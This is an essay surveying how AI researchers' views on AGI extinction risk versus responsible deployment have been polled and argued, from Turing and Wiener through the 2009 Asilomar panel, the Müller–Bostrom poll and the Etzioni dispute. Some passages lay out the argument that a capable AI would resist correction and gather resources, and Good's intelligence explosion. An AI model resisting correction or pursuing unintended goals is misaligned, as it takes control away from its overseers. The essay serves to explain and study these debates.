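# Extinction risk or responsible deployment: what AI researchers think about AGI

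## The two views and how a field's opinion is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta all aim to build something like it. Some AI researchers fear that AGI could end humanity, or leave people alive with no say in their own future. Others think this fear distracts from the harm that AI systems already do, and that the pressing task is to deploy AI responsibly. Newspapers present both views as what "AI researchers" believe. Pollsters and professional societies have tried to find out which view is closer to the field's opinion, but their results depend heavily on what they ask and whom they ask.

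### What the terms cover

The definition of AGI above is loose, and no tighter one is widely accepted. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a literature survey from two decades ago had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. When a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model (frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the time), people largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed about whether that justified the claim. Companies write many of the definitions, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) gives this as a reason to expect even less agreement, since each company tends to describe whatever its own best model can do. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that "human-level" is also vague, because people differ enormously in skill, schooling and tools, and the phrase doesn't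 specify which humans to compare with.

A pollster has to pick one definition of AGI, and the choice greatly changes what respondents are asked to forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and the researchers checked, lists eight targets that forecasters use. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, with little human involvement. Another is "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

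Surveys have defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differently. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to consider whether this is feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts it. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the term for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A machine could meet the earlier definition and still fall well short of the later one.

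Forecasters also differ in which stage of AI development or adoption they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues note that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because a capability can exist in one laboratory long before it changes an economy.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Bostrom, a philosopher, introduced the concept. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) in Oxford remarked that "extinction risk" is sometimes the better phrase because everybody understands it. "Extinction risk" is also narrower. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 2% chance that everyone dies and a further 8% chance that people survive but machines make every important decision forever. She should answer 2% if a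 pollster asks about extinction and 10% if the question is about existential catastrophe.

Responsible deployment means testing, documenting, limiting, monitoring and taking responsibility for AI systems as people put them to use. For example, a hospital that buys software to flag suspicious X-rays would test it on its own patients' images, record what data the maker used to train it, restrict it to the kinds of patient for whom it tested well, keep counting missed tumours after installation, and name someone responsible for them. The hospital needs to keep counting because earlier tests can't cover everything. In *Future of AI Research*, a 2025 panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Karen Myers explains that engineers cannot exhaustively test systems as broad as today's, and that some systems change their behaviour while in use.

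### The two views, as their holders would put them

People who hold the extinction-risk view think preventing an existential catastrophe from advanced AI should be a leading priority now. They argue that people are bad at writing down exactly what they want, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, so a very capable system is likely to pursue objectives that differ from ours. Almost any objective is easier to reach if the system keeps running and gathers resources, so such a system would have reason to resist correction and, being more capable than we are, might succeed. There is not yet a dependable method for alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend.

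Holders of this view also argue that if humanity goes extinct soon, people will probably have caused it. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, observe that nature has not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries. Laplace's law of succession, a rule of thumb, puts the chance of an event that has not occurred in *n* trials at 1/(*n* + 2). That gives a chance of 1/102, just under 1%, that nature will wipe out humanity in the next century. This is an upper bound, since counting the roughly 3,000 centuries since *Homo sapiens* appeared would lower it to about 0.03%. Critch and Krueger also argue that an AI system need not be general or human-level to cause extinction, a possibility that survey questions beginning "assume HLMI exists" leave out.

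The deployment view is that the urgent task is good practice in deploying AI of any kind, rather than averting a single future catastrophe. Its best-known statement is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. "Normal" means normal in the way electricity is. "To view AI as normal is not to understate its impact", they write, in a passage that Berkman Klein Center's *AI Normal Technology* (2025) quotes. In slides for a talk, Narayanan expects the transformative effects "over decades". On that timescale, the way hospitals, courts and companies adopt AI determines how much harm it does, and they can learn as they go. The policy that follows is resilience, meaning institutions that can absorb a shock whatever its source. Narayanan and Kapoor think that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence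 would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal. They also see little use in planning now for a superintelligent world. In their analogy, reproduced by Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

A researcher can hold either view without denying the facts behind the other. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss misaligned AI at length, and describe only what they take to be the median outcome. Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that the AI systems of that time posed no existential risk, and that solving those systems' safety problems might help later. Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who chaired the ethics and safety chapter for AAAI, call it "misleading" to sort researchers into an ethics camp concerned with present harms and a safety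 camp concerned with future ones.

The main disagreement is over whether ordinary good practice will still work as AI systems become more capable. Responsible deployment relies on trial, error and repair, which works well as long as people survive to make the repairs. Critch and Krueger worry about safety techniques that work on today's systems but fail on stronger ones, and give people a false sense of security in the meantime. Someone who expects decades of gradual change has less reason to fear this than someone who expects recursive self-improvement to bring the same change within a year or two.

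### Four questions that sound like one

Asking whether AI researchers are worried about extinction combines at least four questions: whether a catastrophe is possible, how likely it is, how it ranks among a researcher's worries, and what people should work on now.

Calling a risk possible is a weak claim. Critch and Krueger call existential risk from AI physically possible but say they are not trying to show it is likely. A probability estimate needs to specify the event, the deadline and any conditions, since a 20% chance by 2100 is quite different from a 20% chance ever. Researchers often give a figure for "P(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, without these details. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many experts give no time frame, and that "doom" may mean extinction or permanent disempowerment, depending on the speaker.

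Ranking introduces a different ambiguity. People may call a scenario concerning because they think it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their question about concern cannot separate these reasons. What to work on now also depends on whether anyone knows how to make progress and how many people are already trying. Grace and colleagues sensibly ask respondents whether a problem is important and, separately, how valuable it is to work on it today.

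A researcher who builds speech recognition software might think there is a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and be nearly certain that AI-made fakes will distort elections within a few years. She could consistently say that misinformation worries her most, because the catastrophe is distant and unlikely and she has no idea what she would do about it, whereas she can already see the fakes and could help detect them. A pollster who asks for probabilities, as Grace and colleagues did with 2,778 authors, will count her among those who see a 10% chance of catastrophe, while one who asks for a single chief worry, as some have done since, will count her under misinformation. Two newspapers could then cite her answers in support of opposing claims.

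Marta's colleague Tomas puts the chance at 1%, a tenth of her figure. He multiplies it by eight billion people, gets 80 million expected deaths, and leaves his job to work on alignment. Marta might reply that his 1% has no data behind it and could as well be 0.01%, which would mean 800,000 expected deaths. So Tomas holds the extinction-risk view even though his estimate is lower than Marta's, and she may well hold the deployment view.

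### Surveys

A survey starts from a sampling frame, the list from which the pollster picks people to invite. Surveys of researchers often use the author lists of some set of conferences, because these are public and include email addresses. The findings apply at best to the people on the list, which leaves out researchers whose employers don't let them publish.

Most people invited to a survey don't answer. Suppose a pollster invites 1,000 researchers, 200 reply, and 80 of those (40%) see at least a 10% risk. The true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the 800 others agree, to 88%, if all of them do. Both extremes are implausible, but the replies alone can't rule them out. Low response rates are common. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, and an expected rate of around 10% for those sent to more than 20,000 people.

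Self-selection skews a survey when the people who choose to answer hold different opinions from those who don't. A pollster can reduce it by paying respondents and by keeping the invitation vague so that nobody joins because of the topic, and can check for it by comparing the careers, regions and citation counts of those who answered with those of people who didn't. Grace and colleagues did all of this, but the comparison can't detect a difference of opinion between two people with identical CVs. Self-selection can also happen within a survey. AAAI let members choose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% chose the one on robots and other AI with a body. Alan Mackworth, who chaired the chapter on that topic, warned readers to keep the bias in mind.

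A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question. For example, a pollster can ask "In what year will the chance reach 50%?" or "What is the chance within 20 years?" Someone with settled beliefs would answer both consistently, but people often don't. The effect can be very large for small probabilities. Grace and colleagues report an experiment in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Those who first saw example odds of rare events gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower. Grace and colleagues suspect that people with quantitative training are less susceptible, which is plausible, but it doesn't justify treating anyone's estimate as precise.

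Even with perfect answers, somebody has to summarise them. Say ten researchers estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe this century, and their answers, in per cent, are 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 30 and 90. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 5. The answers add up to 153, so the mean is 15.3. Four of the ten are at least 10. Hence three headlines, all true:

- Typical researcher puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 5%
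- Researchers put the risk of AI catastrophe at 15% on average
- Four in ten researchers see at least a 10% risk of AI catastrophe

Without the person who said 90%, the mean falls to 7% while the median stays at 5%. Four of the ten people said at least 10%, but only two said more than 10%, because people like round numbers and two of them said exactly 10%. The right summary depends on its use. The median fairly describes the middle of the field. Someone who wants a single probability to act on, and who trusts all ten people equally, has a good case for the mean, since it gives weight to the chance that the person who said 90% is right.

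### Statements, panels, interviews and tournaments

A signed statement shows that particular people will publicly endorse particular words, which is valuable when the people are eminent and the words are blunt. It doesn't show what share of the field agrees, because nobody knows how many researchers read it and declined to sign. Signatories may also have quite different reasons and probabilities in mind. A short statement collects more names partly because it leaves out more of the points people might disagree on.

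A panel report has the opposite strengths. For the AAAI report, the association's president, Francesca Rossi, chose 24 experienced researchers, who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, with monthly calls and a full-day meeting. People who argue for that long can produce careful reasons and find out where they disagree. But the result depends heavily on who is chosen, and a text that everyone can accept tends to leave out the sharpest opinions. AAAI also ran a survey, with 475 respondents, because 24 people can't represent a profession.

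Interviews are the best way to learn why somebody holds an opinion and whether they understood the question. Vael Gates, for instance, conducted structured interviews with around 100 AI experts about their views on risk. An interviewer can ask someone who answers "10%" what they mean by it. But interviews cover few people, and the interviewer's follow-up questions may steer their answers.

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for precisely worded events, see each other's arguments, and revise their estimates. The precise wording removes much of the confusion over definitions. Organisers usually include "superforecasters", people with excellent records on questions that resolve within months or a few years, but Sarma and colleagues doubt that skill at short-range questions carries over to events without precedent. Scoring makes tournaments work on other questions, but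 nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it.

### Whose opinion counts as the field's

None of these methods settles who counts as "the scientific community". The usual choice is researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences, because they know how the systems work and there are enough of them for a large sample. But they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues say of their own respondents. Someone can publish excellent work on image compression without having thought much about extinction.

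Staff at the leading companies see models before the public does, but they also own shares in those companies, which could bias their stated opinions in either direction. Some critics suspect that companies play up extreme dangers to make their products seem important and to divert attention from harm they already do. Conitzer and Russell reasonably question how much a firm gains from telling customers that its technology may kill them.

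Safety specialists have studied the question most. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) makes the case for giving this weight: many people who are highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. The trouble is that people tend to enter the specialism because they are already worried, so a poll of them partly measures who applied for the job. (A poll of conference authors has the same problem in reverse, since people who think AI is likely to end in disaster have a reason not to build it.)

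Scientists in other fields know things that AI researchers don't. An epidemiologist can judge whether a new pathogen could kill everyone, and an economist can judge how fast firms adopt new machinery. But few of them can say what the next model will be able to do, so for that they have to rely on AI researchers, whose judgment is in dispute.

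## 1951 to 2009: early warnings and a panel that saw little cause for alarm

Warnings that machines might take over from people are about as old as the electronic computer. The mathematician Alan Turing gave one of the first on a BBC radio programme from Manchester, saying in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) that we should "expect the machines to take control". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another passage from that year, in which Turing said that even if we kept the machines subservient by cutting their power "at strategic moments", we would "feel greatly humbled" as a species.

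### Wiener's bottles and Good's explosion

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explained how people might lose control of machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine that people haven't put in. His counterexample was IBM's checkers program, which scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed its past games, and changed the weights to those that best matched the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

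Wiener worried about giving such a machine the wrong purpose and finding out too late. Suppose a manufacturer programs a bottle factory for maximum output. Unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also considered a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear war. It would have to train on war games, because people probably wouldn't survive enough real nuclear wars to train it. If the scoring of the game doesn't match what the country wants, the machine may get a winning score by destroying the country. Wiener argued that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really want. These dangers can arise with a machine that is faster than people, even if it isn't cleverer.

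Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, disagreed in the same journal four months later. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by the programmer's rules. This is true, but it doesn't solve the bottle manufacturer's problem, because his factory did exactly what he specified. Samuel wasn't persuaded, and later wrote in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

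I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the war, thought about machines that *are* cleverer than people. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He then reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
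2. So an ultraintelligent machine would be better at designing machines than any person.
3. If people designed it, then it can design something better than people can, which means something better than itself.
4. The same goes for the machine it designs, and for the one after that.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". It is the original version of what people now call recursive self-improvement.

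The argument's weak point is how much each machine improves on the last. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) points out that the argument assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. If we accept that, we can score the best human designers at 100 and the first machine at 110. If every machine improves on its predecessor by 10%, the twenty-fifth scores over 1,000. If each improvement is half the size of the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the scores level off at about 121. Every machine designs a better one in both cases, but only the first case deserves to be called an explosion. Chalmers also allows for "defeaters", such as a war that wrecks the technology or a decision by people or machines to stop.

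Good's argument by itself doesn't imply that the intelligence explosion would be bad. He began his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good usually leave out this condition. He also found a 1998 biographical note in which Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines. A large part of the extinction-risk view combines Wiener's argument that a fast machine might do harm with Good's argument that it might be far more capable than anyone trying to correct it.

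### Why most researchers avoided the subject

Few AI researchers took up either argument, partly because the field had embarrassed itself with predictions. In a report for the Open Philanthropy Project, a research funder, Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the early forecasts and found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". Good guessed in 1962 that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and in 1970 that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive around 1994, give or take ten years.

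Funding declined along with the predictions. Around 1973 the American military's research agency cut its AI funding, and after a critical report by James Lighthill the British government ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. Researchers call such periods "AI winters". Historians disagree about when this one occurred, and Nils Nilsson, one of those Muehlhauser cites, counts 1975 to 1985 as boom years. The boom came from expert systems, programs that did narrow jobs such as configuring orders for new computers and made money without anyone having to promise a thinking machine.

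In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying there would be a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and other researchers complained of invented quotations.

In AAAI's 2025 report, Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell describe how this affected the profession. Other computer scientists often regarded AI with suspicion, and even many machine learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" and stressed their statistical rigour instead. AI researchers learned not to speculate about the future and left that to others, including philosophers such as Bostrom. Chalmers, writing from outside the field, similarly notes that although Good was an eminent academic, few people appreciated his paper at the time, and later discussion took place mostly on internet forums, in popular books, and at workshops run by the independent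 Singularity Institute.

The silence is weak evidence of what researchers privately believed. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The survey didn't measure how sure they were. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005. Researchers who kept quiet during those three decades may have thought the danger absurd or remote, or may not have wanted to sound like cranks. The AI scientist Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that his field had always been on the border of respectability "and therefore on the border of crackpottery".

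### The panel at Asilomar

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then AAAI's president, set up the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI asked the panel to consider when AI might reach or surpass human abilities, and to respond to fears of losing control of it. The brief mentioned Good and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when machine intelligence rapidly surpasses ours.

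The panel had 25 members, nearly all prominent AI researchers. They included Sebastian Thrun, who built self-driving cars; Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell from machine learning; Barbara Grosz; and Margaret Boden, who had written about AI as a philosopher. Seven members, including Horvitz and Selman, also served on AAAI's 2025 panel. The 2009 panel included none of the best-known people who took the singularity seriously, such as Vinge, Bostrom or the inventor Ray Kurzweil. After several months of email and telephone calls, 19 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

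David McAllester chaired one of the panel's three subgroups, on pace, concerns and control. The interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), records "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity, and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and shifting attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

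Milind Tambe's subgroup worked on those challenges. It wanted more research on protecting privacy, on smooth handovers between machines and people, and on machines that can explain their reasoning and indicate how uncertain they are. It also worried that criminals or hostile governments would build malware that learns about its victims over a long period and then acts in secret. The panel knew of no such case but wanted work on defences to start before one occurred. David Waltz's subgroup, which covered ethics and law, discussed who is liable when an autonomous system does something damaging that nobody foresaw, how machines should advise on medical treatment or the targeting of weapons, and how people are affected by machines that act as if they care about them but feel nothing.

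This is the deployment view, sixteen years before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The panel wanted researchers to work on the ordinary problems of putting AI into use, and thought that talk of utopia or catastrophe distracted from them. Much of its list has held up well. AAAI's 2025 report describes scammers who use AI to change their faces during a video call, and autonomous weapons already in use in war. (Misinformation, which came top among ethical concerns in AAAI's 2025 survey, is missing from the 2009 list.)

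The panel didn't dismiss the larger fears entirely. Its members agreed on the value of better ways to understand and verify everything a complex system might do. Some wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" properly, distinguish the forms it could take, and estimate how likely each was. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) captioned a photograph of a robot that recharges itself "Servant now, master later?", but also reported that the researchers generally discounted the idea of a centralised superintelligence.

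### Why the panel was comfortable

Horvitz and Selman advise scientists to share "the rationale for the overall comfort" they feel, but their own report gives surprisingly little of that rationale. They come closest when they explain why their meeting was less urgent than the biologists' meeting in 1975. The biologists had just learned to modify genetic material and had recently been through a moratorium on the research, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its scientists found somewhat disappointing.

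This was a decent argument in 2009. Good's date of 1978 had passed, and so had the whole range of dates he gave in 1970. But slow progress is evidence about when machines will outdo people, and very little evidence about what will happen once they do. Someone could agree with the panel about the pace of research and still think Wiener was right.

Horvitz and Selman also attribute the fears to lay people, novelists, film-makers and futurists. Most of the people discussing the fears did belong to those groups, partly because researchers had left the discussion to them. That isn't a reason to think the fears are wrong, and the description doesn't fit Turing, Wiener or Good, none of whom the interim report mentions.

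Good's argument has only a few steps, so a sceptic should be able to say which one fails. The improvements might shrink with each generation, a designer might need slow physical experiments as well as intelligence, or people might never hand over the design work. Horvitz and Selman don't say which of these objections, if any, the panel had in mind, and they give no dates or probabilities. AAAI had asked about timing, and its page on the study calls Tambe's subgroup "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing". The interim report calls it "Shorter-Term Challenges".

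It is also a little odd to tell the public that an event is unlikely while some of your colleagues are asking for research to define it. You can consistently think something is improbable and want a better estimate, but you don't have much to announce yet.

The phrase "overall skepticism" obscures at least one strong disagreement. Just after the newspaper story appeared, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described a conversation with McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, in *The Singularity* (2009), a post on his blog Computational Complexity. McAllester wouldn't commit to a date for the singularity, by which Fortnow meant computers out-thinking humans, but said it could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. Horvitz and Selman don't report how many others agreed with him, and AAAI's page on the study lists no final report that might have included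 this.

### Selman's second thoughts

The argument from slow progress lasted about five years. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency, and that the warnings, which came from outside the field, had seemed alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He wrote that the mood had since changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically, but he didn't say how large a fraction or how he knew.

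Selman's main reason was that machines were beginning to see and hear. For fifty years researchers had written programs for reasoning, planning and search that needed someone to supply a description of the surroundings. Even Thrun's car Stanley, in 2005, drove "blind" by Selman's account. Once perception worked, researchers could combine it with those older techniques, which Selman expected to be a "game changer".

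Much of the improvement came from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed computers and datasets several orders of magnitude larger. Selman noted that researchers had not predicted this, and that many had given up on neural networks. He also mentioned large engineering teams and strong commercial interest from companies such as Google and Facebook, on a scale new to the field. So the panel's best argument depended on a trend that AI researchers failed to forecast even a few years ahead. That is a reason to discount the panel's reassurance in 2009, and to be careful with any confident date that researchers have offered since.

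Selman was less sure what to do about it. The biologists of 1975 faced immediate risks and could reduce them by containing their experiments and banning a few. Selman thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder, since face recognition already existed and driverless cars need autonomy too. He preferred to build safeguards into the systems, either as provable limits on their behaviour or as a separate program that monitors an AI while it runs.

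## 2012 to 2022: the first polls of AI experts and the quarrel over their meaning

Selman gave no figure for the "good fraction" of AI researchers who had grown more worried, and few polls existed. In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie had polled computer scientists on questions including the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. In 2006, at a Dartmouth College conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of 123 people said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years.

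In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) collected these results and added their own poll, run between November 2012 and May 2013.

### One poll, four groups

Müller and Bostrom, both philosophers at Oxford, invited 549 people in four groups, and 170 answered (31%). They used the lower bar for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), matching a typical person in most professions. Respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Then, assuming that HLMI would exist at some point, they divided 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

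| Group | Asked | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Mean probability, "on balance bad" | Mean probability, "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford, 2012 | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
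| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

Across all groups, the median year for a 90% chance was 2075. Müller and Bostrom left out the 28 people who answered "never" for the 90% level, and counting them would push the date later.

Müller and Bostrom added the last two columns and wrote that experts put the probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. This figure is an average of the probabilities respondents gave, not the share of experts who expected a bad outcome. The average would be 30% if three of ten respondents were certain of disaster and the other seven were certain of avoiding it, but also if all ten gave disaster a 30% chance.

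The average depends heavily on the mix of groups. People from the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 answers, and they put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24%, three times the figure from the most-cited authors. They were hardly hostile to AGI, since they wanted the field to go back to building general AI. Perhaps people who think AGI is achievable also find it easier to imagine it going wrong. They also expected faster change, giving a median probability of 90% that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of HLMI, compared with 50% among the most-cited authors. The Greek association and the most-cited authors better represent established AI researchers. Those two groups put about 20% on a bad outcome of either kind and 6% to 8% on an existential catastrophe.

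Those figures come from 55 people, and the other 295 or so in the two groups may well have disagreed. The invitation said that Bostrom would use the answers in his forthcoming book *Superintelligence*, which probably attracted some people and put off others. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI who had given a keynote at the 2011 conference, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to reply. Three did, and the two from the most-cited group expected HLMI sooner than their colleagues. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents were more sceptical about dates, but three replies are too few to rule it out.

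Accounts of the polls soon left out these caveats. In December 2014, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* said a survey of "the world's top-cited living AI scientists" had found that they strongly expect HLMI this century, though only 29 of the 100 scientists had responded.

### Bostrom's book and the 2015 letter

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people could do unlimited harm if its objectives were wrong, and that work on the problem should begin long before such a machine exists. He wrote that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk voiced similar worries, and newspapers covered the subject widely.

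On 11 January 2015, a group of researchers released *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, listed just over 70 scientists and safety researchers among the first signers. More than 11,000 people have now signed.

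The signers agreed that AI was progressing steadily, that its benefits could be huge, and that research on making it robust and beneficial was "both important and timely". They wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Their closest reference to danger was the phrase "potential pitfalls". They did not mention extinction or ask for a slowdown, and they cited the Asilomar panel as a forerunner.

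So people with very different opinions could sign it, and they did. The signatories included Bostrom, Musk and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about superintelligence. They also included Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, both chairs of the Asilomar panel, and Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who attacked Bostrom's case the following year. Someone who only wanted driverless cars to brake reliably had good reason to sign, so the signatures don't show that thousands of researchers feared extinction.

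Bloggers and journalists also traded lists of eminent researchers on either side. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the widely read blog Slate Star Codex, answered a list of sceptics with a list of worried researchers. It included only prestigious people who had made several strong statements, which are much better evidence of belief than a signature on a mild letter. But such a list can't show what share of the field agrees, and the post questioned whether the two lists amounted to a controversy in the usual sense.

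### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Etzioni thought that Bostrom relied too much on polls like Müller and Bostrom's, and ran a different one. According to *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by the research project AI Impacts, which collects AI forecasts, AAAI emailed 193 of its fellows in March 2016 and 80 replied (41%). AAAI fellows are people it honours for contributions to the field over ten years or more. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

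Nobody chose "in the next 10 years". Six people (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose "never". Etzioni reported these results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline saying the experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat. Russell, one of the best-known people warning about the risk, had himself chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll.

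Etzioni infers from "most fellows think superintelligence is more than 25 years away" that "most fellows don't think it is a threat". The inference fails because when someone expects superintelligence doesn't determine how dangerous they think it will be. One fellow might expect it in 2060 and give it a 30% chance of killing everyone, while another might expect it in 2060 and think it will be perfectly safe, and both would choose the same answer in the poll. Only the answer "never", which 20 fellows (a quarter of the respondents) chose, rules out danger from superintelligence. Expecting AI soon also doesn't reliably go with rating the risk as high. According to a Slate Star Codex post about a later survey, earlier research had found only a modest correlation between the two.

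Dafoe and Russell report that Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Perhaps he meant that nobody should worry about anything so distant. That premise would have filled the gap in his argument, but it is a claim about priorities, and he hadn't polled anyone on it. Dafoe and Russell answered that most people don't ignore climate change just because its worst effects are decades away.

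Some of Dafoe and Russell's other points are weaker. They cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 called extracting energy from atoms "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But experts have also erred in the other direction, as Herbert Simon's and Good's missed dates show. Dafoe and Russell also note that more than half of the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll saw at least a 15% chance of an outcome that was "on balance bad" or worse. That means 15 or more people, and "on balance bad" might include mass unemployment, which is far less severe than a threat to humanity's existence.

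Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, welcomed the agreement that scientists should judge AI risk by data, and said time would settle the rest.

Sceptics had a better argument, that work on the problem was premature. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects many versions of this argument and tries to refute them. One popular version compared the work to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the reply that people were already spending heavily on more capable AI, so a fairer comparison would be planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. This reply works against people who thought nobody was trying to build AGI, but less well against Michael Littman, a computer scientist who said that designing safety mechanisms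 for AGI without understanding AGI was like engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that the safety work may take longer than building AGI, and that researchers have already published a good deal of it. Littman could accept both points and still doubt that the published work would fit the systems that are eventually built, and in 2016 nobody had evidence on whether it would.

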